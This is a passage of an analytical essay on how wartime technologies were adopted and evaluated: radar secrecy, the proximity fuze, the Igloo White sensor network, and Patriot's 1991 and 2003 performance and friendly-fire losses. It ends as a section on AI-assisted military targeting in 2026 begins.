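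The Germans were slow to copy the magnetron. In June they were making about six a week, and by early autumn bombs had destroyed the works that made most of them. Bauer blames the slow pace on bombing and a shortage of engineers, not a lack of skill. The receivers were much easier to make. A radar pulse weakens on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. An enemy receiver picks up the outgoing pulse, whose strength falls only with the square. Even a crude receiver could therefore detect H2S from far beyond the range at which H2S could show anything useful.

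The simpler of the two receivers, Naxos, had a small spinning aerial, a crystal detector and an amplifier, and showed the direction of the signal on a screen. Workshops built three or four a day by hand. The German navy had five in operation by May 1943. By July, the more sensitive Korfu receiver had measured the wavelengths of British sets during a raid on Berlin. According to the glossary in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), Korfu gave ground stations a bearing on bombers using H2S, while the airborne version of Naxos let night fighters home on them. By most accounts, the fighters began using Naxos in January 1944, almost a year after the crash.

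Nobody has a good figure for how many bombers the RAF lost because of Naxos, but Lovell did estimate the losses from the earlier caution. In a second interview, *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, he says that concern for the magnetron's secrecy delayed his team's equipment by six months. He thinks this mattered little to the bombers, which had other navigation aids, but that Coastal Command could have used the time to save nearly a million tons of merchant shipping from submarines. At about 5,000 tons a ship, that is some 200 ships. Lovell calls his estimate "just calculation", and he may have overrated equipment he had built himself, but even a tenth of the estimate would be about twenty ships.

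The RAF could have reduced the risk of capture by flying the magnetron first over the sea, where a wreck would usually sink. Instead, bombers carried it over occupied Europe about a month before Coastal Command began using its own centimetre-wave radar.

### Keeping the proximity fuze away from land

American ships fired proximity fuzes at sea, but armies could not use them on the battlefield. According to Allen's article for Warfare History Network, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, banned the fuze anywhere the enemy could recover and copy it. The leaders of the US Army Air Forces were particularly worried. Earle Partridge, one of their generals, said in an interview quoted by Flight Journal that he had feared German anti-aircraft guns with proximity fuzes more than German bombs with them.

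In March 1943 the British Air Staff attributed 30% of bomber losses to anti-aircraft fire. The total loss rate was 4.7% of sorties, so anti-aircraft fire accounted for losses on about 1.4% of sorties. If the proximity fuze had made German guns three times as effective, as it did for the US Navy, total losses would have risen to about 7.5%, which Bomber Command could not have sustained for long.

The ban had exceptions. Ross (2013), in *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, notes that gunners used the fuze against flying bombs in England and later at Antwerp, where duds would have fallen in the sea or behind Allied lines. In December 1944 the Allies allowed their artillery to use it against troops. It burst shells above the ground, so fragments hit men lying flat or sheltering in open trenches. Ross quotes General George Patton's record of using it near Echternach, Luxembourg, on the night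 of 25 December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes.

Flight Journal reports an intelligence estimate from February 1945 that Germany would need at least six months to put a captured fuze into production. If the Germans picked up a dud in late December, they could not have made copies before late June, after their surrender in May. If the Allies had released the fuze for the Normandy landings in June 1944, Germany could have had copies as early as December by the same estimate, with five months of bombing still to come. Germany might still have failed, since the fuze had strained even American industry. If it had succeeded, the Allies could have lost hundreds of bombers.

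But Allied infantry fought for six months without the fuze. Nobody seems to have estimated how many lives it would have saved, after subtracting those lost to early bursts. A forum discussion, *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*, includes a summary of a book by Ralph Baldwin, one of the fuze's developers. It suggests that commanders may also have wanted to wait for the right moment to use the fuze against ground troops. Swinton had made much the same argument, but it was more convincing in 1944 because the fuze was already reliable enough to use in quantity.

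### What the user learns

The usual reply to people like Swinton is that both the user and the enemy learn from combat, which is a good reply when the lesson is hard to get any other way. H2S radar worked well at Hamburg, where the river and the nearby coast stood out on the screen, but Berlin was so large that it filled the screen with light. Photographs from the three Berlin raids of August and September 1943 suggested that only 27 of 1,719 sorties had dropped their bombs within three miles of the aiming point. Flights over English towns might have hinted at this problem, but Berlin's defences made it much worse by keeping crews from checking the screen against the ground. Later that autumn, crews using H2S did better against several other distant cities because the sets were more reliable, more aircraft carried them and the crews had more practice.

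The argument hardly applies to Window. The RAF's main problems with it were the size of the strips and the lack of a machine to drop them, and the RAF would have found both in any serious preparation for using it. But the Germans learned a new way to control their fighters within three nights.

A military can sometimes learn from using a new weapon while the enemy sees very little of it. The US Navy had almost two years of practice with the proximity fuze before the Army's artillery used it, and the fuze's developers built jammers to find out how an enemy might interfere with it. This is much harder with equipment that stays on enemy-held ground, as the United States found when North Vietnamese troops learned to deceive its sensors. An adversary with access to an account can study a deployed AI model without capturing anything.

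The enemy may also learn the wrong lesson. At Flers, the Germans saw slow tanks that broke down and responded mainly with better bullets, while Haig saw the same failures and still ordered hundreds more tanks.

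## The sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths through the jungles of southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. In December 1967 the US Air Force began testing sensors along the trail to find trucks for its aircraft to attack, in a programme code-named Igloo White. By 1972 the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, probably several times as many as North Vietnam had at any one time. The sensors could detect trucks, but the Air Force could not reliably tell what its bombs did to them. Even an accurate count of trucks hit would not have shown how much North Vietnam could still deliver.

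### McNamara's alternative to bombing the North

American aircraft began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam in 1965, but by the following year Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara doubted that it was doing much to help the war in the South. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, the alternative began in January 1966, when Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a barrier of barbed wire and mines to slow infiltration and give aircraft targets. Admiral Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, thought it would take too many troops and probably fail. McNamara funded research on it anyway, then asked JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, to evaluate the idea that summer.

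By then he had already decided to test a barrier, so the study was unlikely to stop it. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman recalls working out the basic scheme with five of the scientists in one afternoon.

In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966) proposed a combination of mines, sensors, patrol aircraft and air strikes that would cost about $800 million a year to run. They warned that North Vietnam might find countermeasures to the first version within a few months, and thought the barrier worth building only if it was continually improved. They also knew little about their target, and the people who briefed them disagreed even about whether the trucks drove with their lights on.

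The scientists planned for air strikes to destroy about 30% of the trucks that tried to cross the barrier, and presumed that North Vietnam would not keep sending trucks at that price. Suppose that it did. A truck crosses once with a load and again on its way back, with a 70% chance of surviving each crossing. The average number of loads it delivers is then

0.7 / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.4.

At the scientists' average load of two tons, each truck would deliver about 2.7 tons before bombs destroyed it. By Nalty's figures, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. If it had lost 5,000 a year, those trucks would have delivered about 38 tons a day, and the scientists thought that the main communist units in the South might need as little as 10 tons a day. North Vietnam could therefore have sustained those losses for as long as its allies kept sending trucks.

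McNamara also wanted a line of manned strongpoints just south of the border between North and South Vietnam. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted construction, which stopped early in 1968, leaving the sensors in Laos as the remaining part of the plan.

### How a passing truck led to an air strike

Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sounds, while seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. Planners arranged the sensors in strings along a road so that a convoy would set them off one after another, and the timing would reveal its speed. If two sensors a mile apart reacted six minutes apart, the convoy was moving at ten miles per hour. An aircraft arriving 15 minutes after the second signal should look for the convoy two and a half miles past the second sensor, unless it had turned off the road.

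A circling relay aircraft passed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. The centre had two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful available at the time, according to a fact sheet from the Vietnam War Commemoration, a US government programme. Its analysts received a new printout every five minutes. When a target looked worthwhile, they alerted a controller in a flying command post, who called in an air strike.

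In May 1968 Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official, toured the centre. He wrote that it was hard not to be swept up in its beauty, just as it was "almost impossible to be an agnostic in the Cathedral of Notre Dame". He still wondered whether the campaign was reducing the flow of supplies, because the North Vietnamese responded with so little urgency. According to Sullivan, nobody in Southeast Asia thought any meaningful experiment could establish the system's capabilities.

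Staff at the headquarters of General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, concluded that the sensors, relay aircraft and computers all worked as planned. The first and last steps of the operation were weaker.

At first, planners could place sensors only on roads they knew about, and a fast jet flying over defended jungle could not drop each one exactly where they wanted it. A quiet string of sensors could mean that there was no traffic, that the batteries had run down, or that the trucks were using another road. The last two were silent failures, much like a bombe passing over the right Enigma setting without stopping.

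The system was worse at finding soldiers on foot. The designers had counted on tiny mines that would make a noise loud enough for the sensors to pick up when someone stepped on them, but the humidity in Laos soon ruined the explosive. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing at Nakhon Phanom, drove a staff car over some of these mines without setting any off.

Air crews had trouble finding what the sensors had detected. Nalty gives the results for the first four months of testing.

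| December 1967 to March 1968 | Number | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets the centre reported | 4,665 | 100% |
| Targets that aircraft looked for | About 2,300 | 50% |
| Targets that crews found | 547 | 12% |
| Attacks | 282 | 6% |

The Air Force did not look for about half of the targets because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and more urgent battles. Crews found roughly one in four of the targets they did look for. The others may have been false alarms or trucks hidden by cloud and trees, and the analysts could not tell which.

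The crews claimed 384 trucks in these attacks. But late in 1967, airborne controllers looking for targets sometimes saw 150 to 250 trucks in a single night, driving with their headlights on. The Air Force could already see more trucks than it could attack, so finding more did little good at first.

Later the Air Force used the sensors' signals to predict where on the road a convoy would be, and bombed that point. Crews saw their bombs flash in the dark but rarely had evidence of damage. General Slay, a senior Air Force officer, doubted anyone could prove that this method had destroyed a single truck.

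### Sensors at Khe Sanh

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded US marines at Khe Sanh, a base in South Vietnam close to the Laotian border. The Air Force interrupted its tests on the trail and used the sensors to help defend the base. Some sensors transmitted to Nakhon Phanom and others directly to the marines, who had portable receivers.

One night the sensors detected troops moving towards a hilltop outpost, and the marines' artillery broke up the attack. Part of the force apparently turned aside, crossed ground that had no sensors, and stormed a different position, where the marines drove it back only after fierce fighting. This is about as close as the programme came to a controlled comparison, though one night is too little evidence to measure how much the sensors helped.

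The base's commander, Colonel David Lownds, thought that the sensors had saved lives by doing the work of manned outposts. Westmoreland gave most of the credit for Khe Sanh's survival to B-52 bombers. Deitchman, who visited Nakhon Phanom in March, reported that the sensors could locate groups of men and estimate their size to the nearest hundred. The sensors could not show how many men the shells had killed, so even at Khe Sanh the Americans could only partly check their results.

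Finding troops with sensors was much easier at Khe Sanh than on the trail. The North Vietnamese had to come to the base, there were few ways to approach it, and the marines' guns were in range and already loaded. If the gunners fired at the wrong place, they would find out when the attack came. Brigadier General George Keegan, head of intelligence for the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war in Laos, feared that Khe Sanh would lead people to overestimate how well sensors could find troops elsewhere.

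### Counting 46,000 trucks

From the autumn of 1968 the Air Force concentrated on trucks each dry season, roughly November to April, in campaigns called Commando Hunt. It had up to 700 sensors working at a time in 1969–70 and more than 800 in 1970–71. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number dropped along the trail at 20,000.

The sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, and laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft cost another $450 million. Running the system cost about $200 million a year, apparently not counting the air strikes. The scientists' estimate of $800 million had included the bombs.

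The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 19,000 trucks in 1970–71, and about 27,000 in the other three dry seasons combined. The 1970–71 campaign lasted 203 days, so the claims averaged 94 trucks a day. In 1966 officials had told the JASON scientists that about 600 trucks were operating in Laos at any time. Even if that number had grown fivefold, to 3,000, the claims would mean that the Air Force was hitting the equivalent of the entire fleet every month.

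By most accounts, the CIA discounted the claims by as much as three-quarters, and American officials in Laos thought North Vietnam had only about 6,000 trucks in total. A discount of three-quarters would reduce the 1970–71 figure to about 4,800 trucks, which North Vietnam could have replaced with roughly a year's imports.

The original figure isn't impossible, because mechanics could repair damaged trucks, and a truck hit on three different nights would count three times. North Vietnam also ordered far more trucks in 1971, as it might have done after heavy losses. But Nalty points out that its other imports also rose steeply, and that most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972. It was more likely preparing for the losses it expected in that offensive.

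The truck figures gave reason for suspicion before anyone dropped a sensor. The JASON report mentions an earlier air campaign that had reportedly destroyed about 1,400 trucks by mid-August 1966, more than twice the 600 supposedly in Laos.

### How a truck counted as destroyed

The Air Force's best aircraft for attacking trucks were gunships, transport aircraft fitted with side-firing guns and night-vision sensors. In the usual account, a crew could report a truck as destroyed if they hit it with a 40-millimetre shell or saw it explode or burn. They judged this in the dark, from thousands of feet up, under fire from the ground. An explosion might come from the truck's cargo or from supplies stacked beside the road.

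Nobody could safely check claims of destroyed trucks on the ground. Photographs taken the next morning often showed few wrecks, and airmen are said to have joked about a "great Laotian truck eater" that came out at night. The North Vietnamese had good reason to drag wrecks away to clear the road and salvage parts, so a road without wrecks was consistent with both true and false claims.

By most accounts, the Air Force tested a gunship on parked trucks in 1971 and found that many of the trucks it hit could be repaired. New counting rules then cut that season's total by about 1,500 trucks, or only 7%. The test was a good one, but the Air Force ran it only after years of counting trucks.

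The scientists had foreseen that success would be hard to measure. Deitchman and colleagues warned that supplies already stored in the South could hide the effects of even a perfect barrier for months. They wanted ground observers to count trucks before and after the barrier went up, which would have measured how many got through. That number mattered much more than how many trucks the Air Force had hit.

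The count of trucks hit was available every morning, and a higher number made the crews, their commanders and the whole programme look good. Such a tally, like recent counts of AI-assisted strikes in Iran, measures the attacker's activity and gives little indication of what the enemy can still do.

### How the North Vietnamese kept the trail open

North Vietnam relied mainly on labour. Dinh Duc Thieu, the general responsible for supplying the war in the South, said 30,000 people worked on the trail, and American estimates were higher. The workers filled craters, built bypasses, hid roads under vines and potted plants, and laid bridges just below the surface of rivers. The whole network may have reached 12,000 miles of roads and trails, and the Americans discovered more of it each dry season.

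American habits made the air campaign easier to counter. The Air Force bombed much the same narrow points every year, so the North Vietnamese could station repair crews and guns there in advance. In 1971–72 they ran convoys in the late afternoon, after the daytime patrols had left and before the night patrols arrived. Their gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in four dry seasons, and in the last of these, missiles drove the gunships away from the busiest parts of the trail. Aircraft losses, photographs and North Vietnamese accounts document these countermeasures fairly well.

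The evidence for deception is weaker. Thieu believed his side could tell when an aircraft was dropping sensors, because it dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. Soldiers could then look for the sensors and destroy or avoid them. Nalty mentions playing recordings of truck noise only as a possibility. Popular accounts add that the North Vietnamese drove cattle past the sensors and burned oily rags beside undamaged trucks to make them look destroyed. These stories are plausible, but nobody has shown how often the tricks worked or that they changed the course of the campaign. From May 1968, the Air Force put explosive charges in some sensors because it worried about the enemy studying them.

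Deitchman and colleagues had predicted nearly all of this in 1966, including false signals, new roads and more anti-aircraft guns. They were most worried that the North Vietnamese would use false signals to lure aircraft into ambushes. They also thought it would be hard to jam the sensors by running hundreds of truck engines all day. Using a road without sensors was simpler and probably did more to defeat the system than any recording.

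### Why supplies kept arriving

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked how the system had missed so many of them after running for more than four years. His analyst C. V. Sturdevant replied that much of the equipment had probably travelled at least part of the way on roads unknown to the Americans, and acknowledged that everyone now knew the estimates were wrong. He thought that sensors could have detected the preparations if there had been enough to cover most of the roads, but that this would have taken too many lives and too much money.

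Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail, and that more than two-thirds of this reached the battlefield. So for every 100 tons imported, about 5 tons set out and at least 3.3 arrived. Even if bombs had destroyed everything that didn't arrive, North Vietnam could have delivered the full 5 tons by sending 7.5, which would have taken another 2.5% of its imports, plus the trucks and drivers to carry them.

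The bombing did make the war harder for North Vietnam. Keegan thought it impeded 10% to 15% of the enemy's supplies, and Thayer thought it probably set a limit, though a high one, on the fighting in the South. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, argued that the amount of cargo getting through fell sharply in the last two main campaigns. He suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. But he recognised that North Vietnam could usually decide when to fight, and so make a small flow of supplies last a long time.

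The Soviet Union, China and their allies supplied the trucks and most of the cargo, so destroying these supplies put little direct pressure on the government in Hanoi. The people working on the trail suffered badly, but not enough to stop it from functioning.

McNamara originally compared the sensors with bombing North Vietnam, and by that standard they look better. The Air Force lost 541 aircraft over the North, and the dry-season campaigns over Laos lost less than a third as many. Nalty judges that neither kind of bombing made North Vietnam back down.

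In 1976, after an agreement between Egypt and Israel, American civilians began using similar sensors to monitor the approaches to mountain passes in the Sinai desert. The sensors were better suited to this job than to the trail because the desert had little vegetation and few routes to cover, and the operators were checking that both sides kept the agreement, so they didn't have to estimate damage.

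In Laos the strategy was a bigger problem than the technology. The sensors detected trucks well enough on known roads, though the system never did much against troops on foot. Better sensors would have found more trucks, but North Vietnam needed to get only a small share of its imports through and could wait when supplies ran short. The inflated truck counts made it easier for the United States to continue the campaign without confronting this weakness. Supply became a serious problem for North Vietnam only in the spring of 1972, when its army committed itself to months of heavy fighting that used up supplies quickly, and the United States mined its ports and bombed its railways.

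## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army developed to shoot down Soviet aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, after a few months of hurried changes, it became the first system to defend against ballistic missiles in combat. The Army initially claimed that Patriot had stopped nearly every Iraqi missile it engaged, but auditors later found strong evidence of success in only about one in eleven engagements. In 2003 Patriot did much better against missiles, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

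### Adapting Patriot to ballistic missiles

A Patriot battery usually has one radar, a control station and eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar tracks both the target and the Patriot missile, and a computer in the control station steers the missile towards the target. When the missile gets close, a proximity fuze detonates a warhead that throws out metal pellets. The pellets are lethal at up to 5 or 10 metres, so the missile doesn't have to hit the target.

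*Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, describes how the Army adapted the Patriot system. Patriot units first went to Germany in 1985. With a software change called PAC-1, completed in 1988, a battery could defend itself against certain Soviet ballistic missiles but could not destroy their warheads. The Army developed the PAC-2 missile, which had larger fragments and a faster fuze, to destroy the warheads. A Patriot and a ballistic missile can approach each other at about 3.5 kilometres a second, covering 10 metres in 3 milliseconds. If the fuze reacts a little late, the fragments will hit the fuel tanks instead of the warhead.

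When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the U.S. Army had three PAC-2 missiles. Factories began working around the clock, and by the end of January 1991 about 600 of the missiles were in the Gulf region.

Iraq's main ballistic missile, the Al-Hussein, was also faster than the ones the Army had prepared for. It was a Soviet Scud with longer fuel tanks and a much smaller warhead, and it flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile. The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, took less than a week to change the software to handle the higher speed. They learned only during the war that the lengthened missile usually broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The warhead then came down in a spiral with a stream of debris behind it, and Patriot had to distinguish the warhead from the debris.

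### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

After the radar first detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it would be next. The computer then processed echoes only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. It confirmed the target and kept tracking it if the missile appeared there, but lost the missile if the gate was in the wrong place.

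The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011..., which goes on forever, as a third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO's figures match a fraction that stops after 23 binary places, which makes each count too short by

0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

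In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the timing error grew to 0.34 seconds. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers nearly 700 metres in 0.34 seconds.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

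Once the gate had shifted by 50%, the target was outside it. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

A steady clock error should do little harm if the computer only needs the interval between two readings, because subtracting one reading from the other removes most of the error. In the usual account, programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software, so the two readings no longer had the same error and the old fault became dangerous.

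The fault mattered little under the conditions Patriot was designed for. Its designers expected it to face aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for days, and faced targets about three times as fast. Any test under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

### Two weeks of warning

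Patriots had no built-in data recorders. External recorders were available, but American commanders chose not to use them for fear they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

The office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February, far faster than the US Navy had repaired its torpedoes. But the Army then needed ten days to get the software to every battery, because it had to arrange transport during the war. The new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

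Meanwhile, crews could have solved the problem by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting twice a day would have kept the shift below about 30% and taken at most three minutes a day. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not specify how long or tell them to restart. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. They could have worked out the limit from the Israeli data by simple proportion, since a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after twenty.

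Alpha Battery's crew had little chance of noticing the fault. If a battery discards a real missile because the gate is in the wrong place, the screen probably looks much as it does when there is no missile. The crews didn't know that the way they used the system was dangerous, and the people who understood the fault didn't know the crews were using it that way.

### How many Scuds Patriot destroyed

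Patriot crews engaged about 44 Scuds in the Gulf War, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by physicists. All the Patriots fired at one Scud count as one engagement. The Army's estimates of Patriot's success rate fell over the following year, and two outside studies gave much lower figures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the Army's evidence, and Lewis and Postol (1993), two scientists at MIT, analysed television footage.

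| Who made the estimate | Successful engagements |
|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | 96% |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence in 9%, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| Israel's former defence minister and wartime chief of staff, 1993 | At most one over Israel |
| Lewis and Postol, 1993 and later | No evidence of a destroyed warhead in 27 to 29 engagements |

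Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of success. The Army counted an engagement as successful if Patriot destroyed the warhead, disabled it or pushed it outside the defended area. According to Patriot project officials, Israel counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

The evidence was also poor. Davis found that Patriot operators had reported several times that they destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. One engineer gathered much of the ground evidence in Saudi Arabia, often after others had filled in the craters and taken away the debris. His draft report assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, but some units had not looked for any. He also mistook a photograph of a fuel tank for one of a disabled warhead.

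A Patriot battery's own records could not establish whether it had destroyed a Scud. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze might go off at up to six times the distance at which it could damage a Scud, and that the system would still record a kill. The operators, like the aircrews who counted flashes among the trucks in Laos, could see that something had exploded but not what it had done to the target.

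Lewis and Postol's method was controversial because ordinary television cameras record only 30 frames a second. A Scud falling at 2 kilometres a second moves 67 metres between frames, while a Patriot has to explode within about 10 metres to destroy it. Nobody could measure 10 metres from the footage, but a large miss was still visible. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the Patriot's fireball first appeared at least three frames of Scud travel, or about 200 metres, from the Scud. Even if the Patriot had exploded a full frame earlier, it would have been more than 130 metres from the target when seen from the side. They found 24 clear misses in 32 attempts.

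In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Lewis and Postol looked at what happened next. In several cases an object fell out of the fireball at the speed expected of a warhead, and a flash on the ground followed. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that such flashes might come from burning fuel or the force of the impact. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, he and two Raytheon employees objected that Lewis and Postol's criteria "virtually guarantee" a finding of failure.

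Sullivan and colleagues did not analyse the tapes again, but they checked the method and found most of the objections weak. One of their arguments does not depend on measuring miss distances. The Army's final figure of 59% means 26 successes and 18 failures. Lewis and Postol counted 19 engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage, which is more failures than the Army reported for the whole war. The two counts could be reconciled if Patriot had pushed the warhead off course in two of those engagements and the Army counted them as successes, but Patriot would then have to have succeeded in 24 of the remaining 25. One member of the panel doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead, although he supported the panel's overall conclusions about the videos.

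Choosing between Lewis and Postol's zero and GAO's 9%, which amounts to about four Scuds, is harder. All four might be among the 16 or so engagements that Lewis and Postol could not score. If the footage were a random sample, the chance of that would be only about 1%, but reporters filmed from hotel roofs in a few cities, so it was far from random. Patriot probably destroyed at least a few warheads, but nobody collected the data needed for a better figure. Without that data, nobody can tell whether a correct clock would have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. It would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire, but the battery might well have missed.

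### Whether Patriot was still worth sending

According to a history quoted on the blog Isegoria, Patriot was very effective regardless of its interception rate. In the usual account, Iraq fired Scuds at Israel to draw it into the war and break up the coalition, which included Arab states. Patriot batteries gave the Israeli government a visible defence to show its people, and Israel stayed out.

This is a reasonable argument for sending the batteries. The alternative in January 1991 was no missile defence, and a weapon that stops one Scud in twenty is better than that. But American diplomacy and air attacks on the launchers also gave Israel reasons to hold back, so it's hard to know how much Patriot contributed. Its political value depended on people believing it worked. That might justify some optimism in public during the war, but for a year afterwards, when the Army needed to know how the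 system had performed, it kept making claims it could not support. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* quoted a warning that it would be a disaster if soldiers expected Patriot to stop nine missiles in ten and it stopped closer to one in fifty.

Patriot's record against missiles was much better in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, found that nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot defended, and that the batteries engaged all nine. The board counted eight successes, which other sensors had observed, and one probable success. None of the missiles did any damage.

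*Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) reports a less favourable count by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank. Of the 23 missiles Iraq launched, she counted nine that were intercepted, one that blew up by itself, four that were out of range and nine that Patriot should have stopped but did not. The board's count leaves out missiles that were not heading for a defended area, which may account for the difference. Samson's stronger point, made in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), was that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds. The board accepted that they were slower and did not break up, but thought that their short range made them fairly demanding targets. Patriot's performance in 2003 therefore showed that it could protect troops from ballistic missiles, but not that it could have stopped the Scuds of 1991.

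### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the opening days of the war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. As at Barking Creek in 1939, the defenders had shot down an aircraft on their own side. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, were killed.

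The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Ground crew had checked its IFF equipment before the flight, but it developed a fault, probably in its power supply, that may not have shown up in the cockpit. The airmen could not follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF because they didn't know they needed to.

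All coalition aircraft could also answer a simpler, unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. That may be why they never received the codes. Without the equipment, they also could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

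On 2 April two Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the battery had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was the enemy's.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly.

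Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would need 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew, to show that the error rate was below one in 20,000. Even this low rate had serious consequences because enemy missiles were so rare. If one counts only the nine Iraqi missiles and the two aircraft, 18% of the targets that Patriots engaged were friendly.

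### Why the crews trusted the computer

The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The British inquiry similarly found that crews learned to react quickly and engage early but were taught little about recognising false alarms. Such training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

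The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the target by sending an IFF signal and got no reply. But the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as hostile, so the crew learned almost nothing new. Asking an AI model to confirm its own answer has much the same problem. A useful check would have needed other information, such as the approach routes of returning aircraft or a report from another radar. At Bletchley Park, a clerk could test a bombe's answer on the rest of the message, but the Patriot crew had no similar test and only a minute to act.

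The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they thought a missile was approaching, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. They followed the rules of engagement, so it would be unfair to blame the accident mainly on their psychology. The Army had given them a computer with overly broad criteria, trained them to trust it, and sent them to war without the equipment they needed to check its classifications.

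The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more control for Patriot's operators.

Giving operators more control has a drawback in heavy missile attacks, when people cannot assess each target in time. The Army had designed the automatic mode for such attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2% of its targets, and a crew that paused over every alarm might have let many missiles through. But in 2003 Patriot crews faced an average of one threatening missile every three days, so they could have been more suspicious of alarms.

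## Frontier AI in military use in 2025 and 2026

Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by the American company Anthropic, helped US planners choose targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Nobody has published error rates for such models in military use, so they are immature by the definition applied to the older cases. Most of the public evidence about their failures in the US military comes from two mistakes made during that war and from anonymous officials.

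### What a language model does in a headquarters

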